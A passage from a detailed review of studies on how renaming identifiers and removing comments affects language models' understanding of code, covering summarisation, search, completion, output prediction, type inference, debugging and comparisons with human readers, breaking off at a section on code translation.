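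For summaries, part of the loss comes from the measure. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words, not necessarily adjacent, that a summary shares in the same order with a reference summary. A model that reads `overdue_charge` may well write "overdue charge" where the reference has "late fee", and ROUGE-L gives no credit for the equivalent phrase. GPT-4o-mini lost 3.4 points with placeholders and about 2.5 with near-synonyms, which keep most of the meaning. Llama 3 70B lost 2.5 points with placeholders and 2.3 with near-synonyms.

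An exploratory experiment shows that this measure depends little on a program's structure. Shen and colleagues shuffled all the tokens of each program, so that it was no longer a working program, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo for a one-sentence summary. It scored 15.04, about the same as for intact code with placeholders instead of informative words (14.97), and below its 18.75 for the intact originals. The researchers saw no comparable pattern on other tasks. Word overlap between short summaries is therefore not reliable evidence of whether a model follows a program's logic. The graded summaries of Le and colleagues are better evidence, though they depend on another model's judgement.

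### Matching, search and completion

In the matching task, half the descriptions were correct and half came at random from other programs. GPT-4o-mini rejected every wrong description under both original and placeholder names. Its accuracy fell because it accepted fewer of the correct ones: 76.51% with the original names and 59.45% with placeholders.

Some of those rejections are reasonable. Given `min(var0 * var1, var2)` and the description "works out a late fee", a careful reader could answer no, because nothing in the code mentions lateness or money. The task offers only yes and no, so it can't distinguish a model that misread the arithmetic from one that read it correctly and found no evidence for the description. Llama 3 70B also made the opposite error when the code carried a donor's names, accepting about 18% of the wrong descriptions, though it rejected all of them under the original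 names. Shen and colleagues tested separately whether such errors follow the meaning of the donor's names.

Search results depend heavily on what else the code contains. The usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the right function comes first, a half if second and a third if third, and the average is often multiplied by 100. Placeholder names lowered the score from 91.48 to 72.15 for Text-embedding-3 and from 93.05 to 72.77 for CodeBERT. GraphCodeBERT has the same design as CodeBERT but also receives information about how values pass between variables. Its score fell less, from 93.98 to 79.81.

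Wang and colleagues grouped their C and C++ functions by what each one relies on. For functions that use only the standard library, placeholders barely affected the search model Voyage-code-3, whose mean reciprocal rank fell from 86.93 to 84.22. The score fell from 92.10 to 77.18 for functions that use data types defined by the project, and from 85.43 to 58.58 for functions that call the project's own helper functions, even though the searched text included the helpers' code.

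Two of their examples suggest why. One function returns `('0' <= d) && (d <= '9')`, which checks whether a character is a digit. The characters 0 and 9 aren't identifiers, so renaming doesn't change them and they still reveal the function's purpose. Another function checks whether certain bits are set in either of two fields of a custom data structure. With placeholder names for the function, structure and fields, a reader can follow the check but can't tell what it is for.

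Missing information doesn't explain the whole loss here either. On the functions with custom data types, OpenAI's embedding model fell from 81.66 to 37.14, far more than Voyage-code-3 did on the same code. A benchmark's average therefore depends on its mix of functions as well as on the model, and the choice of functions could make search look fairly robust to renaming or very fragile if an evaluator reports only the average.

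Completion gave the least expected results. The four models that Shen and colleagues tested had no written problem descriptions and had to infer the goal from the opening lines, yet all four did better with placeholders than with near-synonyms. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 even scored higher with placeholders (89.37%) than with the original names (86.22%). Shen and colleagues hypothesize that near-synonyms bring in new associations while placeholders are neutral.

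The model may also be able to infer the rest of a function from its opening lines. In one of the paper's examples, the function first divides a list's sum by its length, and the model also sees a sample call with the correct result, which together narrow down what the remaining code could be. The model may also have memorized solutions, because the problems come from HumanEval, an old and widely copied benchmark. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that contamination could have affected both the original scores and the size of the drops. High scores on these problems with placeholder names are therefore weak evidence that a model could complete an unfamiliar program without its names.

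### Predicting what a program returns

To make output prediction demanding, Le and colleagues kept only programs with many possible execution paths, which left 37 classes and 96 competition solutions. The models had to work through each program step by step. The table gives pass@1 in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Programs and model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alike strings | Medical terms | Misleading names |
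|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes: GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| Classes: Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| Classes: DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Classes: Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| Competition: GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Competition: Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| Competition: DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
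| Competition: Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Of the 32 scores on renamed code, 31 are lower than the matching scores on the original code. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, although the comparisons aren't independent because they reuse the same programs and original scores.

The size of each drop is much less certain. Each of the 37 classes accounts for 2.7 points, so GPT-4o's loss of 6.4 points with placeholders is two or three classes. The paper gives no margins of error. If renaming changed the result on a fifth of the items in a single run, roughly as in the invented example above, the 95% interval would be about plus or minus 14 points for 37 items and 9 points for 96. Averaging five runs reduces the random variation in a model's answers, but not the uncertainty from testing so few programs. Most of the drops in the table are smaller than these margins.

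Look-alike strings gave the lowest score in six of the eight rows. On the competition programs, they lowered the models' scores by 14.1 points on average, compared with about 7 for placeholders and 3.2 for misleading names. The models more likely mixed up the look-alike names than relied on what names mean, since working step by step means repeatedly writing down which variable holds which value. Reliance on meaning would make this order hard to explain, because a false description should do at least as much harm as none. On the classes, however, misleading names and placeholders did about equal harm. Le and colleagues instead favour memory as the explanation, which they tested with changed inputs.

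They also describe the overall result in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Their analysis reports double-digit drops for nearly all the models on the competition programs, but their conclusion describes scores on program behaviour as "largely invariant" unless names affect what the program does. The table fits neither description well. Only 6 of the 16 drops on competition programs reach ten points, and five of those six involve look-alike strings, Llama 4 Maverick or both. However, the average loss with plain placeholders is about 7 points, which is too large to call the scores invariant. The results support a modest loss of uncertain size that varies a good deal by model and naming scheme.

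Results for later models are mixed. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) partly repeated *CodeCrash*, a 2025 test of how models reason about altered code. They tested 14 models on CRUXEval, a set of short Python functions. They replaced each function's identifiers with names drawn at random from 50 large Python projects, favoring common ones. The new names were therefore familiar but probably irrelevant to the function, which avoids the confusion that look-alike strings cause. They also ran each renamed function to check that its output hadn't changed.

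Accuracy fell by an average of 4.3 points across the 14 models, or 2.8 points excluding GPT-5.2, which fell from 99.24% to 75.75%. GPT-5 Nano fell from 97.20% to 93.88%. Gemini 3 Pro started level with GPT-5.2 but fell only to 98.37%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The drop was statistically significant for four of the 11 open models.

GPT-5.2's loss should not be attributed to names, because three other changes, none of which involved renaming, brought its score to nearly the same level. It scored 76.40% when Spiess and colleagues changed the structure of the functions, and 79.61% when they kept the original functions but changed the inputs. It scored 76.17% on the original functions and inputs after they added instructions to the prompt about tracking types and errors and replaced one of the worked examples. The result that needs explaining is GPT-5.2's high score on the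 exact published test with the exact published prompt. The model may have memorized the benchmark. The settings may also matter, since the team ran the commercial models with each company's defaults and told them to give only the answer.

This case suggests using a control, which is to compare the effect of renaming with that of a change unrelated to names, such as rewording the prompt. Without that comparison, GPT-5.2 would have looked like the model most dependent on names.

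Gemini 3 Pro's result also has limits, because the functions are short and it solved almost all of them, and a task that is too easy can hide a real effect. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) uses harder versions. Across 400 cases, models did much better with step-by-step reasoning than without it. The best setting still fell from 93.0% on shorter inputs to 77.0% on longer ones, and it stayed below 66% when giving the program's internal values partway through a run. Renaming the variables in those cases would show whether names help a model keep track of a long computation.

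As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test of output prediction on newer reasoning models. In the nearest result from 2026, *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* found that reasoning models made more high-confidence errors where misleading names disrupted their reading. It is therefore still unclear whether the losses that Le and colleagues found would recur in the models people now use.

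### Types that the code settles

Shen and colleagues recognised that the information in names can legitimately help on their four main tasks, so they added a control in which the model has to name a variable's type, meaning the kind of value it holds, such as a whole number, text or a list. The rest of the code doesn't always determine the type. In the fee function, `days_late` looks like a number, but Python can also multiply text by a whole number, which repeats the text, and `min` can compare two pieces of text. A reader can tell that the function is about numbers only from the names.

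An automatic filter selected variables whose type follows from the surrounding code, for example because the program builds a list and stores it in the variable. This left 317 variables from 217 Python projects. The team deleted the comments, docstrings and type annotations. They then made two altered versions of each program by renaming only the chosen variable, once to a placeholder and once to a real name associated with a different type. The model had to choose the variable's type from 15 options.

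| Name of the chosen variable | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Placeholder | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Misleading | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

Compared with the original code, scores changed by between -3.2 and +2.2 points before rounding, and none of these changes is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The only significant difference was in the opposite direction to the one expected, with GPT-4o-mini scoring 5.4 points higher with misleading names than with placeholders (95% interval 1.2 to 9.8).

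This control narrows the study's main claim that giving names too much weight is pervasive across the models and tasks tested. In the four main tasks, names carry part of the answer or make it easier to find. When Shen and colleagues chose a question that the surrounding code could settle, the effect became small and inconsistent. The large drops in the main tasks therefore don't show that a model ignores the code whenever names are available. Part of each drop reflects how much the task depends on names, so an evaluator can't assume that a figure from summarisation applies to a task such as type inference.

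The control has its own weakness, because it differs from the main tasks in both the question asked and the amount of renaming. The main tasks replaced all the local names in a program, while the control replaced only one. A model that loses `days_late` can still learn a lot from `daily_rate` and `late_fee`. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues replaced a single name before asking for a summary. The average ROUGE-L score was 16.78 when they replaced the function's name, 18.49 for a parameter and 19.03 for a local variable. So even in summarisation, the name of one local variable matters much less than the name of the function.

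*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) examines whether a model's internal activity reveals a variable's role, or the job it does in the program. Giving only that variable a neutral name lowered recognition of the role by 0.6 to 1.7 points. This agrees with the type control, but in both cases the words in the rest of the program could still help.

The type questions were also easy. Most of the 317 variables hold simple values such as numbers or text, and the models already scored near the maximum on many of them. Errors were concentrated among dictionaries, which have a more complicated structure because they store values under labels. Renaming every local name in the same 317 programs would show whether the small effect comes from the question or from the light renaming. This test is worth running because scores fell on output prediction, where the code also determines the answer but every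 name was changed.

### Faults and specifications

To find a fault, a model needs to know what the code is supposed to do. If the fee function used `max` instead of `min`, a reader could not tell from the renamed code that this was wrong, but could tell from a description stating that the charge must never exceed the limit. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, gave models such a description with every program. The paper is a March 2026 revision of the debugging study described earlier and covers ten models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and about 750,000 tasks.

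The researchers planted one fault in each program, such as a loop that runs once too often, and asked models for the number of the faulty line. If a model found the fault, they edited the program without changing its behaviour and asked the same model again. Models missed the fault in 78% of these second attempts. Misleading variable names did the least harm, as in the earlier version, and models still found 29.02% of the faults. They found 25.63% with misleading comments and 20.38% with inserted code that never runs. The researchers didn't test placeholder names, so the results cover misleading names but not meaningless ones.

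The 78% figure probably overstates the effect of the edits, because Haroon and colleagues selected programs on which the model had already succeeded. Most of the models found fewer than half of the faults of most kinds, so some successes may have been lucky. A model with a 40% chance of finding each fault on every attempt would miss 60% of the faults it had found when it tried again, even if nobody had edited the programs. Real models are more consistent than this on any one program, but Haroon and colleagues report no second attempt on unedited programs, so we can't tell how much more. The comparison between kinds of edit is more reliable, because all of them started from programs that the model had got right.

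A specification task requires a general statement about a program instead of its result on one input. For the fee function, a specification might be that the result is never greater than `cap`. *SpecEval* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, all now old, using precise specifications written or collected for 204 Java programs. It replaced variable and method names with five random letters or digits and changed the specifications to match, so that no answer depended on a word the model couldn't see.

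After renaming, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 89.71% to 81.37% at choosing the best of four specifications, and from 41.18% to 35.29% at filling a gap in a specification. But when it wrote specifications from scratch, it produced 50.65% of the reference statements, up from 34.17% before renaming. Swapping independent statements also raised this figure, to 47.55%, and reversing the branches of a condition raised it to 48.26%, so the gain can't be explained simply by meaningless names making GPT-4 concentrate on the logic. Something about the original versions, or about how the models answered them, kept the original score low.

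Ma and colleagues also counted how often a model succeeded on only one of the two versions of a program, as a share of the programs on which it succeeded at least once. By this measure, random names were the most disruptive of five kinds of edit for four of the six models. For GPT-4 on the multiple-choice task, the share was 16.3% with random names and 10.1% after swapping independent statements. Swapping statements leaves the names unchanged, so much of the instability would probably have appeared with any edit. The measure also counts improvements as disruption. For example, the score of one small model, Magicoder, for judging whether a specification was correct rose from 44.12% to 60.29% with random names.

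In more recent tests on TLA⁺ specifications by Bisharat and colleagues, the checker compared behaviour instead of matching particular names. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 3.1 points lower after renaming, with a margin of error that includes zero.

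## Telling missing names from misleading ones

A model that scores worse with misleading names than with placeholders may be following the false names, or the mismatch between names and code may just confuse it. An evaluator can't tell which from the score alone and also has to look at which wrong answers the model gives. The donor test of Shen and colleagues makes this possible.

The test starts with two unrelated programs, A and B, such as the fee function and the photo-cropping program whose names it was given (`crop_photo`, `width`, `zoom` and `limit`). The evaluator gives the model A's code with B's names, asks what it does, and compares the answer with the correct description of A, the description of B, and the description of a third, unrelated program. If the answer is closer to B's description than to the third program's, the names have probably moved it toward B's. If it is equally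 far from both, the new names made the answer worse without moving it toward B's. Running the same test with placeholder names shows how much of the loss of accuracy comes from losing the original names.

### Evidence that models follow false names

In the simplest version, Shen and colleagues showed the model the code and the descriptions of A and B, and asked which description was correct. A model that guessed would score about 50%, and one that always followed the donor's names would score close to zero. The table gives accuracy in percent.

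| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Donor names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84 | 81.35 | 52.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63 | 98.63 | 73.27 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98 | 98.63 | 78.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98 | 98.98 | 76.11 |

Placeholders made almost no difference to three of the four models in choosing between two descriptions, but lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 8.5 points when it had to accept or reject a single description. Without names, the code evidently still contained enough information to show which description fitted better, even if GPT-4o-mini was less willing to accept one by itself. Missing information therefore can't explain why GPT-4o-mini lost 23 points with donor names.

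GPT-4o-mini still chose the correct description about three times in four, so the donor names did not simply override the code. GPT-3.5-turbo's 52.39% accuracy is harder to interpret, because the model may have followed the names on about half the programs or may have been guessing. Adding an unrelated third description would help distinguish these explanations, because a model would sometimes choose it if it were guessing but not if it were following the names.

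Shen and colleagues also measured how similar the models' summaries of the renamed code were to each description. The summaries were most similar to the description of A, less so to that of B, and least to an unrelated one. The order was the same when they used the model's own summaries of A and B as the references. So the donor names shifted the summaries part of the way towards B. However, a summary can contain the donor's words and still be right about the code. "Multiplies the width by the zoom, up to a limit" accurately describes the renamed fee function, although it shares words with a description of cropping photographs.

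Code completion gives a clearer example. The original function computes the mean absolute deviation of a list, the average distance of its numbers from their mean. The prompt included the line that computes the mean and a sample call in which the list 1, 2, 3, 4 gives 1.0. GPT-3.5-turbo finished the function correctly with the original names and with placeholders. With the donor names, the function became `even_odd_count` and the variable holding the mean became `even_count`. The model then wrote code that counts the even and odd numbers and returns the difference. For the sample list that difference is 0, not the 1.0 in the sample call.

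In another version of this program, Shen and colleagues swapped the names `mean` and `mean_absolute_deviation`. The function now called `mean` stored the mean in a variable called `mean_absolute_deviation`, and the model returned that variable without further calculation. They suggest the model interpreted the variable by its new name. But returning the mean from a function called `mean` is also a sensible guess, and only the sample call shows it is wrong. The researchers picked the example from programs the model completed correctly before renaming and incorrectly afterwards, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

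### Function names and other names

When Shen and colleagues changed one name at a time, changing the function name hurt the summaries most and changing a local variable name hurt them least. The amount of changed text doesn't explain this order, because a function's name appeared only 1.1 times per program on average, compared with 3.3 for a parameter and 2.5 for a local variable. A function name usually describes the function's purpose, which a one-sentence summary also has to state.

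How much function names matter depends on the task. In *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced different kinds of names and trained a separate copy of GraphCodeBERT on each altered dataset. In a search of Python code, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 68.17 with the original names to 59.8 with random variable names and 55.43 with random names for the functions being searched. Replacing function names also lowered the score more than replacing variable names in Java code search. But when the model had to decide whether two pieces of Java code do the same thing, replacing function names lowered the score by less than one point and replacing variable names lowered it by about two.

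Misleading function names lowered the Python search score much further, to 25.65. The study's other results only weakly support the idea that false names do more harm than meaningless ones. In Java, the score was 58.36 with misleading function names and 60.89 with random ones, and for variables the two kinds of names gave nearly equal scores in both languages. The Python result is also odd because that copy of the model was trained on misleading function names and could have learned to ignore them.

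### Warnings, renaming and further training

If models follow false names only because they have no reason to doubt them, a warning should help. Shen and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt for summaries, separately and together. One added examples of code with altered names, each with a correct summary. The other told the model that the names might have been altered and asked it to replace them with placeholders before summarising.

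These prompts hardly changed the scores on code with its original names, but they improved several of the scores on code with donor names. The best prompt raised GPT-3.5-turbo's ROUGE-L score with donor names from 12.76 to close to 14.08, its score with near-synonyms. That is still well below the 18.75 it scored on the original code. However, a model that replaces every name with a placeholder can't recover the information in the original names, so a fairer target is 14.97, GPT-3.5-turbo's score on code with placeholders. By that standard, the best prompt removed roughly half of the extra harm from misleading names.

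The researchers fine-tuned smaller models, training each one further to write summaries from ordinary code, code with placeholders, or an equal mixture of the two. The table gives ROUGE-L scores.

| Model | Training code | Original names | Placeholders | Donor names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Ordinary | 19.50 | 13.75 | 9.84 |
| CodeBERT | Placeholders | 18.49 | 15.83 | 13.83 |
| CodeBERT | Mixed | 19.31 | 15.91 | 10.37 |
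| CodeT5 | Ordinary | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
| CodeT5 | Placeholders | 20.85 | 19.24 | 14.95 |
| CodeT5 | Mixed | 22.68 | 19.28 | 12.34 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Ordinary | 22.22 | 13.63 | 12.31 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Placeholders | 20.73 | 17.87 | 15.95 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Mixed | 21.34 | 17.81 | 13.17 |

Training on placeholders alone raised scores on donor names by 3.3 to 4.0 points and lowered scores on ordinary code by 1.0 to 1.8 points. The gap between scores on original and donor names shrank from about 10 points to about 5. Mixed training lowered scores on ordinary code by less and raised scores on placeholders just as much, but it raised scores on donor names by less than one point.

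A likely reason is that placeholders are easy to recognise. A model trained on the mixture can learn to use names when they are ordinary words and to rely on the code when they look like `var0`. Donor names are also ordinary words, so the model has no obvious reason to distrust them. This suggests that a model can improve on missing names without improving much on misleading ones, and that evaluators should test both.

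That distinction matters for other proposed remedies. *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025) describes a system that gives a model both a program's text and a graph of its structure. Random names lowered the summary scores of two versions of this system by 1.6% and 0.3%, compared with 15.2% for a model fine-tuned on text alone. But random names don't suggest a false purpose, so the result may not hold for donor names. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2022) addresses misleading names more directly. It treats the useful and misleading effects of names on a model's prediction as separate and tries to remove only the misleading one.

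Warnings also failed with a much newer model than those in Face/Off. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a JavaScript program that simulates physical forces between the points of a network. He renamed `repulsion` to `attraction` and `damping` to `amplification`. When the code was readable, the model corrected false names in every test, though he ran each only once. He then ran the code through an obfuscator, which encodes the names among other changes, and asked the model to make the result readable again.

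In an experiment with four prompts, the model kept both false names in all 12 runs. The prompts ranged from a plain request to a warning that the names might be adversarial, with an instruction to check each one against the algorithm. Guzmán Lorenzo counted the runs himself and found that in 15 of 17, the model wrote a false name in the code but described the operation correctly in a comment or the surrounding text. He knew which names were false when he counted. Even so, the pattern suggests that the model had often worked out what the code did and still kept the wrong name.

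Changing the task worked better than adding a warning. When Guzmán Lorenzo asked for a fresh implementation, the model used the correct names in all five runs, and `attraction` appeared in only one. When asked instead to rewrite the code with correct names, the model added them but kept `attraction` in four of five runs. A second program, which finds paths through a grid, gave similar results for the plain request and the fresh implementation. These results come from only two programs and mainly one model.

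### Human readers

People also rely on names and can be misled by them. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to explain six functions from widely used Java libraries. The developers never saw the functions' names. For each function, some developers saw the original variable names from the start. The others first saw single letters in place of those names, and the researchers then revealed the real names in two stages, one for parameters and one for local variables.

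For three of the functions, the original names clearly helped. Developers who had them from the start took between 2.5 and 8 minutes to understand a function that reverses part of a list, while those who started with letters instead took between 7 and 19 minutes. The developers found parameter names more useful than local variable names in 79% of cases. They needed names to understand details as well as a function's general purpose. Although the code subtracts 1 from the end position, all six developers who started with letters didn't notice that the reversal stops just before that position until they saw the parameter name `endIndexExclusive`.

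For two other functions, the original names made the code harder to understand. One function replaces individual characters in a text, and its parameters are `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. Two of the four developers who had these names from the start concluded that it replaces one whole phrase with another, while everyone who started with letters got it right. The other function has a variable that holds a number, though its name suggests text. One developer with the original names gave up and another answered wrongly, while everyone who started with letters succeeded. Avidan and Feitelson had not chosen the functions for their bad names. With so few developers, the counts are only suggestive, but they show that misleading names occur in respected code without anyone intending to deceive.

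A larger study, *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), tested readers on a task that doesn't depend on names. It asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict the output of short Python and JavaScript functions without running them. Each student answered 12 questions. The functions came in five versions, including one with uninformative names and one with misleading names taken from other programs. Two others rearranged the order in which the code runs, and one of those also had uninformative names.

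The students were right 40.5% of the time with the original names, 38.7% with uninformative names and 38.0% with misleading ones. Each figure is based on 106 to 131 answers, so chance could easily explain the differences. Misleading names went with lower accuracy in JavaScript (26% against 43%) but higher accuracy in Python (50% against 38%). Even the original version had a neutral function name, `myFunct`, so the students never had the most informative name.

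Response times give a better hint of how misleading names affect people. In most versions, correct answers tended to be faster than wrong ones, but with misleading names they were slower. Nguyen and colleagues think quick readers trusted the names, while slower readers traced what the code did. The study didn't control how long anyone spent on a question, so other differences between the students could also explain the reversal.

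In June 2026, *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* compared these students' answers with those of seven small open models on the same 20 functions. Four were reasoning-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them to work through a problem before answering. The other three were tuned to follow instructions or write code. The table shows accuracy in percent for the students and the two strongest models.

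| Reader | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |

Both models did about as well with uninformative names as with the originals, but lost 11 to 12 points with misleading ones. Shen and colleagues found the same contrast when models chose between two descriptions, and here the code fully determines the answer. The main weakness is that the test used only 20 functions, and having each model answer every question many times under different prompts doesn't make up for that. Most of the DeepSeek model's loss came from the ten JavaScript functions, where its accuracy fell from 58% to 38%, compared with a fall from 70% to 65% in Python.

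The study also tested whether the same questions were hard for models and students. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders of difficulty are the same and about 0 when they are unrelated. Correlations with the students were between 0.30 and 0.47 for the reasoning-tuned models and between 0.02 and 0.10 for the other three models. Low accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, because two of the reasoning-tuned models were right only about 5% of the time and still showed some agreement with the students. But a similar order of difficulty doesn't mean the models and students reasoned the same way, since long or complicated functions are hard for almost any reader.

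The most experienced students did better with misleading names (55.6%) than with the original names (40.5%), and no model showed this pattern. The study suggests that experts rely less on names and more on the structure of the code. The evidence for this is limited, because the participants were undergraduates and those of all experience levels together gave only 121 answers to questions with misleading names.

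The evidence that misleading names make models confidently wrong is also weak. In a larger set of functions, confident errors were most common when the new names were far in meaning from the originals and the model was unusually uncertain about the names as it wrote its answer. But there were 8 such errors in 80 answers, compared with 10 in 202 when both factors were low. Across 50 tasks, misleading names made models less confident in their wrong answers on 26 and more confident on 24.

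### When trusting names is reasonable

Shen and colleagues conclude that models give names too much weight, which they call lexical overemphasis. They also accept that using names is "expected and often beneficial", because names usually match what the code does. As an invented example, suppose that names are accurate in 98 of 100 programs and that a model working from the code alone misreads 10 of them. Following the names would then be the better policy, with 2 errors instead of 10. In a donor test nearly every name is false, so the same policy fails almost every time. The test shows what a model does when names and code conflict, but how many errors this causes in practice depends on how often they conflict in real programs.

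Whether to hide names also depends on which errors matter most. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to recognise known algorithms in code. With random names, the models found a smaller share of the real examples (down 4 to 5 percentage points), but the share of reported matches that were correct rose by 5 points for a GPT model, 12 for Llama and 17 for Mixtral. One possible reason is that the models could no longer mistake a method for a particular sorting algorithm because it was called `sort`. A user who wants to find every example would keep the names, while one who has to check each match by hand might prefer to hide them.

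A model has the least reason to trust names when the code alone is enough to answer the question. GPT-4o-mini chose the correct description almost every time when the names were placeholders, so the code was enough, yet false names still changed many of its answers. Names are also unnecessary for predicting an output, where a careful reader can ignore them completely. In these tasks it is fair to say that models rely on names too much, although people sometimes make the same mistake.

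Trusting names is easier to justify when the task is to recover what a programmer wrote. Guzmán Lorenzo points out that the decoded names are the closest available evidence of the original source, so a model asked to undo obfuscation has a reason to keep them. That defence doesn't apply to the runs where he told the model that the names might be adversarial. In those runs, a useful answer would have kept the decoded name and pointed out that it didn't match the calculation. Tests that score only the choice of a description or the words in a summary give no credit for such an answer.

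## Removing comments

Like names, comments can help a model or mislead it. They can also contain facts that appear nowhere else in a program, such as the legal reason for the cap on the late fee. Before deleting comments, a tester has to decide what counts as one, because programs contain several kinds of text that look like comments.

### What to strip and what to keep

| Text | Example | Possible effect of deleting it |
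|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comment | `# State law sets the cap.` | Readers lose information, but the program runs as before |
| Docstring | `"""Return the fee owed."""` | A running program may behave differently |
| Type annotation | `cap: float` | Some programs stop working |
| Licence text | A copyright notice at the top of a file | The model loses a clue to where the code came from |
| Comment for a tool | `# noqa` | A tool gives different results |

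A parser can safely delete ordinary comments. A cruder tool that deletes everything after `#` would damage a string such as `"Invoice #12"`. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) converted each Python program to a syntax tree and back to text. The tree doesn't store comments, so this removes them, but it also standardises the layout. *CodeCrash* used the reformatted program as its baseline, so differences in layout didn't affect the comparison.

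This method leaves docstrings in place, because they are part of the tree. A tester who deletes them separately can change what a program does:

```python
def late_fee(days_late, daily_rate, cap):
    """Return the fee, never more than cap."""
    return min(days_late * daily_rate, cap)

print(late_fee.__doc__)
```

The last line prints the docstring, or `None` if the docstring has been removed. Some command-line programs build their help messages this way, and Python's `doctest` tool runs examples written inside docstrings, so deleting the docstrings also deletes those tests. If a function contains only a docstring, deleting the docstring leaves invalid code. The tester should run the program again after removing docstrings, and report the effect of removing them separately from the effect of removing ordinary comments.

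Type annotations are part of the code, so a test that removes comments should normally keep them. Python doesn't enforce them, but some libraries use them. For example, Python's `dataclass` uses the annotations in a class to determine which fields the class has. Tests of type inference are an exception, because an annotation can give away the answer.

A licence notice often names the project and its authors, which could help a model recall the code. Removing the notice from every version, including the baseline, keeps that clue out of the comparison. Many licences require anyone who shares the code to include the notice, so a published dataset may need to provide it in a separate file.

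Some comments are instructions to tools. `# noqa` makes a Python style checker skip a line, and `//go:build linux` in Go limits a file to Linux builds. A tester should keep any comment that affects how a program is built or run. Markers for style checkers seem to matter little to models. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 pairs of projects that behaved the same but differed in tidiness. In two pairs with similar amounts of commentary, removing these markers barely changed the difference in how much text the model read between the tidier and messier versions.

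Large differences in comments did affect the results. In one pair, the tidier project had about 8,200 more comment lines, and the model read 1.2% more text in it than in the untidy one. After Trivedi and Schmitt evened out the comments, the model read 18.0% less in the tidier project, or 13.0% less after a correction for file length. They don't treat this as a precise estimate, because they did much of the editing by hand and the model's behaviour varied widely between runs.

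### Comments in training and in testing

Repairing a program requires knowing what it should do, which comments can explain. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi, 2026) gives the example of a function that returns `sorted(list)`, which is correct only if capital letters should affect the order.

The researchers collected over 100,000 Java methods, each in a faulty and a repaired version. Only about a fifth had comments from their developers, and many of those comments were poor. The researchers deleted these comments and had GPT-3.5 write five sentences for each method, covering its purpose, the reason for it, how it works, how to use it and what conditions it meets. They then fine-tuned two small models, CodeT5+ and DeepSeek-Coder, once with the new comments and once without, and tested every version on 11,637 methods with and without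 comments. The table gives exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the developer's repair.

| Model | Training code | Tested without comments | Tested with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | Without comments | 3.26 | 3.73 |
| CodeT5+ | With comments | 2.78 | 9.80 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Without comments | 5.57 | 7.90 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | With comments | 5.09 | 12.77 |

The scores are low partly because exact match rejects correct repairs that differ from the developer's.

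Deleting comments from the test code lowers CodeT5+'s score by 0.5 points if the model was trained without comments and by 7.0 points if it was trained with them. For DeepSeek-Coder, the drops are 2.3 and 7.7 points. The same deletion can therefore have a small or large effect depending on a model's training, and outsiders usually know little about how commercial models were trained.

On code without comments, models trained with comments scored only about half a point lower than models trained without them. Most of the 7-point drop therefore comes from losing information the model had learned to use, rather than from unfamiliarity with uncommented code.

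These comments were unusually informative because GPT-3.5 wrote them from the repaired code, so they could reveal the repair. When Vitale and colleagues supplied comments written from the faulty code instead, CodeT5+ scored 2.92% after training without comments and 2.67% after training with them, slightly below its scores with no comments. Comments in real projects probably fall somewhere between these cases. GPT-4.1, a newer model that received no extra training, improved from 6.11% to 8.63% with comments written from the repaired code, but those comments could also have revealed the repair.

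### Accurate comments that cause errors

Even accurate comments can make a model's answer worse. In *Revisiting the Role of Natural Language Code Comments in Code Translation*, Gupta, Meena and colleagues (2026) had models translate 1,100 programs between C, C++, Go, Java and Python. A translation counted as successful if it compiled and passed the program's tests. The programs had no comments, so the researchers used three models to write them.

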